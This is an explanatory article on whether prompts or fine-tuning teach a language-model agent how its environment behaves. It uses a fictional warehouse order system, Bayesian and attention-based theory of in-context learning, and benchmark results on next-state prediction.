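# Prompting or fine-tuning a language model to learn how its environment behaves

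## What it means for a model to know how its environment behaves

A language model agent is a language model that acts on an outside system, such as a website, a code repository or a company database, and uses the results to choose its next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. To act well, the agent has to know what its actions will do. Some of that knowledge comes from pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text. Developers have two main ways to supply the rest. They can put it in the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

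In an invented example used throughout, an agent runs a warehouse's order system. It can look up, edit and cancel orders, and release them for shipping. Under an undocumented rule, an order edited after it has been picked (taken off the shelves by staff) returns to the queue at the next hourly batch. At 10:20 a customer asks to change the flat number on a picked order. The agent makes the change, the system returns a success message, and the screen still shows the order as picked. When the batch runs at 11:00, the order returns to the queue and the parcel misses its van.

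The warehouse is fictional, but real business software has many rules like this one. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for running company processes, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows active in the background. In one case, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. A hidden workflow lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and the lower clearance triggers another workflow, which removes equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent sees only that its calls succeeded. Gupta and colleagues call the failure to foresee such effects "dynamics blindness".

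### States, observations and dynamics

The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from, here the order system with its database and its batch job. Its state is its full condition at a given moment: every order, every stock count, and the minutes left until the next batch. An observation is the part of the state that the agent can read. In World of Workflows, the state is the entire database, and the usual observation is only the reply from the tool the agent called. When the researchers also showed agents a log of every database field that had changed, task success rose by as much as seven times, so some failures that look like ignorance of the rules happen because the agent can't see enough of the state.

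A transition is one step, consisting of a state or history, an action, and what followed. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of actions and observations. The dynamics are the rules that determine what an action does in a given state. People sometimes call them the "implicit physics" of an environment, though they are not always physical laws. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), sorts environments into physical, digital, social and abstract ones. In a digital environment like the warehouse, the rules are written in code.

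Some changes follow directly from an action, and others come from the environment running on its own. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kitchen sink, where the agent turns on the tap and the water then fills the cup. Similarly, the agent's edit only sets up the condition for the hourly batch, which runs forty minutes later, when the agent may be busy with another order. In 2024, GPT-4 also found it harder to predict changes the environment makes on its own than changes that follow directly from an action.

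In symbols, write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The history up to that point is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, and predicting what comes next means computing

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = W(h_t, a_t).$$

$W$ takes the history and an action and returns the next observation, with a hat to mark it as a prediction. Anything that computes $W$ is a world model, a term that researchers use loosely, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In this broad sense, a world model can be a separate model trained for the purpose, a general language model with a suitable prompt, a computer program, or an ability of the acting model itself. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, use a plain list of conditions and effects, with entries such as "when an approval is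 rejected, its sequence becomes 99". The policy, by contrast, takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A model can be good at predicting observations but poor at choosing actions, or the reverse.

$W$ needs the whole history because the latest screen can leave out facts that earlier steps recorded. Even the full history can leave things out. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text-based household game in which a room has a closed drawer whose contents the text never describes. Two games could read identically so far, with a key in the drawer in one and nothing in the other. $W$ receives the same input in both, so a single prediction of what the agent will see on opening the drawer must be wrong in one of them. The best $W$ can do is assign probabilities. This problem is called partial observability, and the history only partly relieves it.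 If the agent put the key in the drawer five moves ago, the history shows that. In the warehouse, the screen at 10:59 reads "picked" whether or not anyone has edited the order. The history would include the agent's own edit but not a colleague's.

Zhu gives another reason to keep the history: past transitions are evidence about which rules are in force. This applies even when the agent can see the full state. For example, an agent that has seen three edited orders return to the queue on the hour has reason to suspect that a rule causes this.

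That matters because the same action can have different effects in two installations of the same software. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, write this into the formula for the next state,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $c$ is the customer's own configuration: its business rules, workflows and approval policies. Two warehouses can run one product with a different $c$.

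Pretraining helps with the general part of this and much less with $c$. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) says that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to answer "what text comes next?" but does not directly train it to answer "what will happen after this action?" Zhu is more hopeful, observing that text is full of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to continue it may well learn a good deal about dynamics. Both can be true of the warehouse agent, which probably knows from pretraining that cancelled orders do not ship but cannot have read a rule that nobody wrote down.

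### Facts, rules and habits

The agent may fail because it lacks a fact, such as the name of the table that stores picking times, or a rule of the dynamics, such as what an edit triggers after picking. It may also know both but not be in the habit of using them, so that it never checks the picking status before it submits an edit.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar division from educational psychology. It distinguishes factual knowledge, conceptual knowledge (principles and the relations among facts), procedural knowledge (how to do things) and metacognitive knowledge (which strategy works when). Facts and rules match the factual and conceptual kinds fairly well. Habit matches procedural knowledge less well, since an agent can state the right procedure and still not follow it.

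*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures the gap between what a model knows about its environment and how well it acts on that knowledge. The agent orders stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks, while six hidden processes, including port congestion and supplier trouble, drive the importer's costs. The prompt explains the mechanics, and with every order the agent must write down what it believes is happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84–88% of the hidden disruptions, usually within a week of onset. Scores were set so that a fixed restocking formula that ignores every warning sign gets 0, and a statistical policy that uses the same weekly reports as the agent gets 1. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the formula. Some of their responses were too late or too small, and others cost more than the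 losses they prevented.

Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of the calculation, since the statistical policy uses the simulation's exact probabilities and the models had only a description in words. Still, telling a model about port congestion is of little use when it has already mentioned it in its own notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a related lapse. Agents with logs of earlier attempts in their prompts spent less effort rediscovering the environment, but on a database-repair task they also increasingly submitted their answer without first running a query to test it.

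The remedies may therefore differ. A line in the prompt, or a tool that lists the tables, will usually supply a missing fact. A rule takes more work, because somebody has to know it or infer it from transitions, and the model then has to apply it to the case at hand. In the warehouse, that means noticing that the order is already picked and that a batch is due. For a missing habit, an instruction to check first may be enough. If the model still doesn't check, training that rewards successful attempts targets the behaviour directly. Deb and Krishnan likewise recommend better support for inference when an agent misreads the world, and better ways of eliciting the right action when it reads the world correctly but fails to act. *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly separates the problems. It proposes a very small adjustment, learned during use, for an environment's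 unfamiliar syntax. It treats misunderstanding of what happens in the environment as a different failure, which earlier work addressed by training a separate world model.

Next-state prediction, or asking the model what the environment will return after a given action, helps tell the cases apart. For example, a developer can ask the warehouse agent what a picked order will look like after 11:00 if the agent edits the address now. If it answers "back in the queue" but makes the edit anyway without warning anyone, another paragraph about the rule is unlikely to help. If it answers "still picked", either it lacks the rule or nobody showed it that the order was already picked.

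### Two places to keep experience

Mirtaheri and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a distribution over outputs that depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context $c$ (here $c$ is the prompt, no longer the customer's configuration). Experience can influence later behaviour by changing either one. Gao and colleagues also count external memory, such as a file of notes, as a place to store experience. But if the agent's weights are fixed, a note affects its behaviour only after the harness copies it into the prompt, so when comparing prompting with training, external memory counts as prompting.

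In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by the prompt alone. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, who defined it to cover both worked examples and plain instructions. The warehouse prompt could state the rule outright, or it could show logs of several edited orders and leave the model to find the pattern. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a model can pick up patterns this way that it never saw in training, with no update to its weights. Whether every rule can be taught this way is a theoretical question, but the model does lose what it learned when the text is removed.

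Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on recorded text by adjusting its weights to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the text before it. A model trained on a skilled operator's actions learns to imitate the operator, while one trained on the environment's responses learns the environment's dynamics. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the second kind of training. Given a state and an action, the model learns to predict the state that followed, such as the error message a flight-booking page returns for an invalid date. The agent then uses the same weights to choose actions, so it needs no separate simulator.

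In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model tries the same task several times and training compares each score with the group's average. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and four of sixteen attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. In the simplest form of GRPO, each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

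A score also provides little information about causes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a supervised example provides information roughly in proportion to its length, while a scored attempt provides a small fixed amount, perhaps a single bit. A supervised record of the 11:00 screen would explicitly include the order's new status. With a reward for punctual delivery, the model would learn only that this parcel was late, and it would need many more attempts to identify the 10:20 edit as the cause.

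Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter reduces the number of trainable weights from a million to 16,000. Thinking Machines found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but do worse when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. Because the base model doesn't change, one server can hold many adapters at once, and each warehouse could have its own.

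Experience added to a prompt takes effect on the very next call, but the model has to reread it on every call, and it takes up space in a limited context window, where old experience leaves less room for new. Experience trained into the weights takes up no room in the prompt and persists from one session to the next. However, changing the weights takes a lot of resources, and Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Gao and colleagues also point out that no one can read a rule off the weights or transfer it to a different model.

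If the warehouse moves from an hourly batch to one every two hours, correcting the prompt takes a minute, but a model with the old schedule in its weights may keep using it until someone retrains it or overrides it in the prompt. Written rules also need updating. Mishra and colleagues had agents keep a readable list of the rules they had inferred from a live ServiceNow system, then changed the system without announcing it. With all three language models they tried, the agent corrected a rule that had changed and added a new one, but did not remove a rule that the researchers had switched off.

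Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues ask whether an agent still needs to learn the rules when it can read them. The warehouse agent has no written rule to read, so someone must first discover the rule from logs or by trial. Is a paragraph in the prompt describing the rule then enough for the agent to predict the requeue and act on that prediction, or does the agent need new weights? What evidence would decide this for a particular environment?

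## Which rules a prompt can teach and which need new weights, in theory

In theory, whether a paragraph in the prompt is enough to teach a model a rule depends on what pretraining covered. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealised model of pretraining. Each training step picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to predict each next token better. A task is any process that produces sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias or a warehouse with a particular set of rules. The tasks are not labelled, so a network that predicts well has to infer the task from the sequence so far.

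The best possible predictor in that position takes a weighted average over tasks. Write $\tau$ for a task, $x_{<n}$ for the tokens so far and $x_n$ for the next one. Then

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau.$$

The first factor is the forecast if the task were known to be $\tau$. The second is the probability of $\tau$ given the tokens so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $P(x_{<n} \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$, which is how well the task explains those tokens times how common it was in pretraining. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, learns to compute something very close to this average, and its weights don't have to change when it is used. A prompt adds evidence at the front of the sequence. This shifts probability from some tasks to others, but it can't add a task whose probability was zero after pretraining.

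In the warehouse example, suppose pretraining leaves the model with odds of 1 to 1,000 that edited orders always return to the queue, and that without such a rule, one edited order in twenty would return for some other reason. Each log of an edited order returning then multiplies the odds by 20. Three logs multiply them by 8,000, bringing them to 8 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the starting odds were 1 to a billion, the model would need seven logs to pass even odds, and if the model gave the rule zero probability, no number of logs would be enough. A sentence stating the rule is also evidence, and may raise the odds as much as many logs would if pretraining taught the model that such sentences are usually true.

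Genewein and colleagues give a condition under which a near-perfect prompt is sure to exist:

$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^{\text{Target}}) \quad \text{and} \quad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^{\text{Target}}) > 0.$$

The $\delta$ means that the target puts all its probability on one task. The other half of the condition means that pretraining gave that task some probability. If both hold, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens will make the model predict almost as well as if it knew the task. If the target is a mixture of tasks, or a task that calls for behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, there may be no such prompt.

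### One coin, or one of two

If a predictor is trained on coins of every bias, all equally likely, the average above simplifies, and the forecast for heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). A prompt with 100 tosses, 20 of them heads, can adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The forecast becomes 21/102, or about 0.206.

Now change the target. Someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and keeps tossing it. After 5 heads and 3 tails, the 0.8 coin explains the record 16 times better than the 0.2 coin, so it has probability 16/17. The right forecast for heads is therefore

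$$\tfrac{16}{17}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{17}(0.2) = \tfrac{13}{17} \approx 0.765.$$

The pretrained predictor gives 6/10, or 0.60, because it still allows for biases like 0.5 and 0.6 that can't occur here.

A prefix of tosses only adds to the counts of heads and tails. Seven extra heads would make this forecast exactly right, since (12 + 1)/(15 + 2) is also 13/17. But in the mirror-image case of 3 heads and 5 tails, the same prefix gives a forecast of 0.65, when the right answer is about 0.24. A balanced prefix of ten heads and ten tails treats both coins alike, but it dilutes the new evidence and lowers the forecast after 5 heads and 3 tails to 0.53. These prefixes fail because the target needs two peaks with nothing between them, while a predictor with this training always has a single peak in its beliefs about the bias, whatever tosses it has seen.

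Weight tuning can change how a network turns evidence into a forecast, so it can move the network towards the ideal predictor's update rule. For the two coins, that rule multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four for each head and divides them by four for each tail.

Genewein and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and on an LSTM, an older type of network. They trained both on sequences of 100 tosses from random coins, adapted them to a target using sequences of 50 tosses, and tested them on sequences of 200. For the single coin, they tried all 64 possible prefixes of six tosses, and none made either network predict optimally. This isn't surprising, since the formula gives 0.125 after six tosses with no heads and 0.25 after six with one head. They got better results with a soft prefix, a short series of vectors that replaces words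 at the start of the input. These vectors are tuned by gradient descent and need not correspond to any real token. Six of them were enough for optimal prediction of the single coin.

On the two-coin target, the soft prefix helped but did not reach the optimum, and lengthening it to 25 vectors made no difference. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did tuning a LoRA adapter on the Transformer. The Bayesian argument strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens, so soft prefixes could have exceeded its limit, but in this experiment they didn't. In another test, a soft prefix made even an untrained Transformer predict random coins almost optimally, though its predictions worsened quickly beyond the 50 tosses used for tuning.

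The two-coin limit has exceptions. If pretraining had included only those two coins, or no coins with biases near one half, a balanced prompt would preserve both peaks. Genewein and colleagues also consider a theoretical predictor that averages over every computable process. For each process, some prompt can make the predictor imitate it, but that prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether short ones exist is an open problem.

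In the warehouse version of the two-coin problem, a single agent serves many sites, half of which requeue edited orders and half of which do not. At each site, the agent should start undecided and commit to one rule after a log or two. A language model has an advantage over the coin predictor because its prompt can include the instruction "each site follows one of these two rules; find out which". Writers in pretraining text often set out two possibilities and then settle on one, so pretraining may well have covered this as a single task.

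Models may not act on such a sentence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told small open models how often a coin landed heads. Models without instruction training mostly ignored this and gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever they were told, while instruction-trained versions did slightly better. Example tosses changed both kinds of model's predictions much more, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though recent tosses counted for more than old ones. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with the same (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) formula. The smaller models' estimates moved too little, and the larger models' estimates often overshot towards 0 or 1. None of these models is close to the current frontier, but the results suggest that the Bayesian predictor is an ideal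 that real models approximate unevenly.

### Eliciting old skills and learning new ones

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a similar limit from the mechanics of the Transformer. In an attention layer, each position gathers information from the others according to weights that sum to one. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}},$$

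where the trained weights determine the scores $s_{ij}$. Putting a single vector in front of the text adds one term to the denominator and leaves the other scores alone. If that prefix takes a share $A'_{i0}$ of the attention, the text gets what remains, in the old proportions:

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}).$$

If a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and a prefix then takes half of its attention, the two words' shares fall to 30% and 15%. The layer's output becomes the old output scaled down, plus a vector in a fixed direction. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores, and so change which word gets more attention.

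Petrov and colleagues then trained very small Transformers on lists of ten digits. They used prefix-tuning, which places tuned vectors in every layer and can do anything that a word prompt of the same length can. A model that had learned only to sort in ascending order reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning, and 0% with a one-vector prefix. Full fine-tuning also reduced its accuracy on ascending order from 91% to 0%. When a model had instead seen four tasks mixed together without labels, a prefix could steer it to any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

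The most useful comparison for judging an environment is between two tasks that a larger model had never seen. A ten-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting a list and adding one to each number, which combines two skills from pretraining. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with a count of how often it appears, since nothing in pretraining had required counting. The number of trainable values doesn't explain the failure, because in a four-layer model a LoRA adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values got 0%.

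These are toy models, and the attention result holds exactly only within a single layer. In a deeper network, the push from one layer changes what the next layer attends to. The first version of the paper said that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but the April 2024 revision of the abstract changed "cannot" to "may not be able to". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also disputes the explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed language models' attention patterns considerably, and long prefixes changed them more, but the prefixes still performed badly. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, since a prefix can take a lot of attention away from the text without changing how the remaining attention is divided within it.

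### How far a prompt can steer fixed weights

Other theorems seem to suggest the opposite. A follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), proved that with the right weights, a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, but pretraining may never produce those weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes the need for particular weights for a broad class of smooth functions. It takes a one-layer Transformer with random weights and constructs a soft prefix in which each vector encodes one example of the function. Attention then averages the examples nearest to the query.

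This is a lookup table with smoothing, and the number of vectors it needs grows quickly. For a typical smooth function, Hsu and Lai's rate implies that cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many vectors if the input has one dimension, and about a million times as many if it has ten. A warehouse state has far more than ten. So the theorem shows that fixed weights can take on a new function, but a developer could hardly use the construction to teach a model how its environment behaves.

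Word prompts are more restricted than soft ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that no Transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers from word prompts of reasonable length. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little influence on its later part. When the prompt is vastly longer than the question, the model tends to give the same answer to different questions, because the question is such a small part of the input. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

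A short rule can determine thousands of an order system's responses, provided the model can already apply the rule. Because these responses aren't arbitrary strings, one argument against short prompts matters less for environments. That argument is that there are far fewer ten-token prompts than thousand-token answers, so most such answers have no short prompt that produces them. A more practical limit, shown by Yu and colleagues, is that in the worst case, a prompt tuned on examples carries its good results over to new cases only if the examples outnumber the tokens in the prompt, up to a constant factor. A two-page prompt refined until it fits a dozen logs may therefore fail on most others.

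Of these results, the one that most expands what a prompt can teach relies on written reasoning. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct one fixed Transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple machine language, and the model writes out each step of the program's execution so that it can look back to see where it is. This is impossible without written steps, because such Transformers are known to be unable to tell even whether a long string has an odd or even number of ones.

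Qiu and colleagues chose their Transformer's weights by hand, so the theorem doesn't show that any commercial model can do this for every program. It does show that the limits of a single pass through the network don't necessarily apply to a model that can write out intermediate steps. For example, the warehouse agent may be wrong about which of forty edited orders will miss the 16:00 van if it must answer at once. With the rule in its prompt, it can check the orders one by one, or write and run a few lines of code. Petrov and colleagues' counting task required the model to output the counts directly, which is a different problem from counting with a running tally or a program.

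### What counts as a new task

The argument therefore depends on what "new" means, and theorists use the word in different ways. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, uses "true" in-context learning only for success on a task that was not in pretraining. By that standard, a coin with a bias of 0.2137 is new if no training coin had exactly that bias. Genewein and colleagues don't consider it new in the sense that matters, because training on coins of all biases taught the network how to handle it. They also concede that it may be hard to tell what is substantially new to a frontier model, since nobody knows the full distribution of its pretraining tasks.

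Tasks can also be new to different degrees. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds the error on a new family of tasks by the error on the pretraining tasks plus a term that grows with the distance between the two. The bound guarantees good performance on tasks close to the pretraining tasks but leaves open how well the model does on distant ones. Nobody can compute this distance for a commercial model and a particular warehouse.

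Many rules that look new are combinations of old ones. The requeue rule combines a condition (the order has been picked), a trigger (someone edits it) and a scheduled job. A model trained on a lot of text about software will have learned all three. Petrov and colleagues' prefix reached 93% in this situation. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows more formally how in-context learning can reach a long task outside pretraining if a plan divides it into subtasks that pretraining covered. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, enough examples can outweigh an unfamiliar instruction.

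Real models may be more flexible than the ideal Bayesian predictor. If training included only a fixed list of tasks, the ideal predictor treats every prompt as one of them. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simple learner trained on 16 such tasks. Its error on unseen tasks first falls close to that of a general solution, then rises as it memorises the 16. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds the same order in another solvable model, where specialisation begins only once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generated the data. The process behind all human text must have an enormous number of parameters, so large language models may still be in the flexible phase before specialisation. This extrapolates from toy models, but it is a reason not to read the Bayesian limits too strictly.

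*CL-bench* (2026) tests language models on tasks that depend on material such as invented legal systems, or laws that the model has to extract from experimental data in the prompt. Models solved some of these tasks. They may have learned something new from context, or they may have applied an existing skill at reading and using statutes to new ones. Researchers need to judge whether a rule is new before the test, because the theory can't be used to predict anything if they call a rule familiar whenever a model succeeds and new whenever it fails.

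### What the theory predicts for real environments

Most rules in business software, websites and code repositories combine familiar parts, such as conditions, permissions, status flags and timers. According to the theory, a capable model given a correct written statement of such a rule, and room to reason, should predict the next state nearly as well as a model trained on the same environment. Experiments in which agents find unfamiliar rules in context test this prediction.

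If the prompt contains only logs, whether the model learns a rule should depend on how unusual the rule is. A handful of logs should be enough to teach it that an edited order returns to the queue, because software often behaves that way. A rule that holds back orders with a prime number of items would need many more logs, even though it takes no longer to state.

Training should work better than prompting where the environment requires an unfamiliar calculation that the model can't write out or hand to a program, such as predicting the raw signal of a new laboratory instrument for which nobody has an equation. It should also help where an agent has to start with the right uncertainty across many sites and a written description of the possibilities doesn't produce it. None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the rule from the available data, or that the result will generalize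 to new cases.

A developer can test these predictions by giving the model the full rules and time to reason, then adding logs and measuring its next-state errors. If the errors keep falling, a prompt can teach the rule, though it may need to be inconveniently long. If the errors level off at a high rate, but a LoRA adapter trained on the same material does well on unseen cases, that is good evidence that the model needs new weights to learn the environment.

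## Testing what the model can already predict

A developer who has logs of the real environment can measure what a model already knows about it before any training. The developer has the model predict the next state for many recorded transitions and checks the predictions against the log.

### Setting up the test

The developer collects trajectories from the real system and holds some out for testing. Holding out whole trajectories is safest, because if step 7 of a session appears as an example and step 8 is the question, the model can often copy most of the answer. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they built training prompts by barring their retriever from the episode each question came from.

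The developer then asks every question under four conditions:

- no help, where the model sees only the history and the action
- rules stated, where the prompt also contains the documentation or a written account of the rules
- random examples, where the prompt contains a few transitions picked at random from the rest of the log
- retrieved logs, where the prompt contains the few transitions most similar to the one in question

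All four prompts should describe the expected output format. Otherwise the examples will raise the score just by showing what a screen looks like.

The test questions also need care, because most steps in most software are lookups that change nothing, so a model that always answers "same as before" can score well. Replies to actions can also be too easy to predict. *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, gave seven recent models the current state, an action and the program code behind that action, and asked for both the reply and the new state. On steps that changed the state, GPT-5.4 got the reply right 75.7% of the time but the new state only 22.7% of the time. No model got more than 23% of the new states right, so a developer who checked only the replies would have greatly overestimated most of them. The models had to answer without a reasoning phase, and would probably do much better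 with one.

Scoring predictions is hard because two correct answers can use different words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, sorts the content of an observation into three types. Content that the history determines, such as the result of a calculation, must match exactly. Details that existed before the session and that nobody could guess, such as the exact version of an installed program, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and process numbers only need the right format and range. In the warehouse, the order's status must match exactly, but any well-formed confirmation number is acceptable. *MemWM* (2026) similarly checks whether a prediction preserves the facts that matter for behaviour. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the trained model predicted the content of the next state but left out the item numbers, so exact matching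 would count every such answer as wrong.

With $n$ questions and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 3.5 percentage points for 200 transitions at 50% accuracy. A 95% interval is therefore about 7 points either way. Comparisons between conditions can be sharper than this, because the questions are the same. If stating the rules fixes 20 answers and spoils 4, the net gain is 8 points with a standard error of about 2.4, whereas two separate sets of 200 questions would give a standard error of about 5. On the other hand, ten transitions from one session are worth less than ten from different sessions, since they tend to go right or wrong together.

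### Reading the pattern

Suppose that one transition in fifty in the warehouse log shows an edited order back in the queue. A random sample of 200 would contain about four of them, so the developer deliberately picks 50, along with 150 ordinary steps. In each of the 50, someone edits a picked order and then looks it up after the next batch. The question has to reach past the batch, because the reply to the edit itself is "success" whether or not the rule exists. These are the invented results:

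| Condition | Ordinary steps correct (of 150) | Requeued orders correct (of 50) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 138 | 3 | 70.5% |
| Rules stated | 140 | 46 | 93% |
| Five random examples | 143 | 7 | 75% |
| Five retrieved logs | 143 | 41 | 92% |

The model can already predict how order systems generally behave, but not what the requeue rule does. Either a sentence stating the rule or a few relevant logs is enough to fix that, so the model doesn't need training to predict better here.

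Five random transitions include a requeued order only about one time in ten ($1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.10$), so most of the prompts with random examples contained no evidence of the rule. The rise from 3 to 7 with these examples is within sampling error, but on its own that doesn't show that the model can't learn the rule from logs.

In another environment, five random example transitions might raise the score from 40% to 85%. Five transitions can't show all the rules of an environment, so the model must have already learned most of them, or similar ones. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the examples shifted probability towards a task that pretraining had covered.

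In a third pattern, the score rises to perhaps 60% and stays there, even when the prompt states the rules and includes more logs, and the model has plenty of room to reason. The model may be missing dynamics that it can only learn through training, but the developer should rule out simpler explanations first. The documentation may be wrong, or the answer may depend on something that the history doesn't show. One check is to give a skilled operator the same inputs. If the operator can't predict the outcome either, the developer should show the model more of the state before trying anything else.

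Bad retrieval can also produce a plateau. Ashok and colleagues tested how often a standard retriever finds the most useful logged transition. They took the 20 transitions most similar to each question, tried each one in the prompt, and noted which gave the best prediction. In the two environments they report, that transition was among the retriever's top five at most 70% of the time. Standard text matching compares the observation and the action together, so one can dominate the similarity score. In three of four environments, agents earned more reward when the retriever first found similar observations and then ranked them by how similar their actions were.

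The main experiment covers three of the four conditions: no examples, five random transitions and five retrieved transitions. It used four open models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, in five environments. Gemma 4 31B also graded all the predictions, including its own, from 1 to 10. Retrieved transitions gave better predictions than random ones in all 20 combinations of model and environment, while random transitions did worse than no examples in 14. For Gemma 4 31B on a simulated shopping site, the grades were 4.0 with no examples, 4.3 with random transitions and 5.8 with retrieved ones. Fine-tuning raised the grade to 6.4, so retrieved transitions gave most of the same improvement without training.

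### Prompted and fine-tuned models in five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested next-state prediction on a much larger scale. Three of their five environments have a limited set of objects and fixed rules: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures). The other two are more open-ended. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and in StableToolBench the model must predict the replies of many different software tools.

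Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate training data in the first four environments, with 40,000 trajectories for each of the three rule-bound ones and 70,000 for WebShop. They kept both failed and successful trajectories. For StableToolBench, which has only single calls, they used 160,000 calls. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response. They tested the models on 200 unseen games in each of the four interactive environments and on 2,000 unseen tool calls. A prediction counted as correct only if the next observation's text and the task-success signal both matched the record exactly.

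Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with seven commercial models, which were given either no examples or three. The table shows the percentage of exact matches they reported for the fine-tuned Qwen model and two of the commercial models.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
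|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 35.1 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 9.2 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

On WebShop, the seven prompted models scored between 46% and 59% without examples and between 57% and 66% with three. The fine-tuned Llama model did about as well as the Qwen model everywhere.

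The amount of data the fine-tuned models needed depended on the environment. In the three rule-bound environments, accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to capture the main dynamics. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. Larger models also helped much more in these last two environments.

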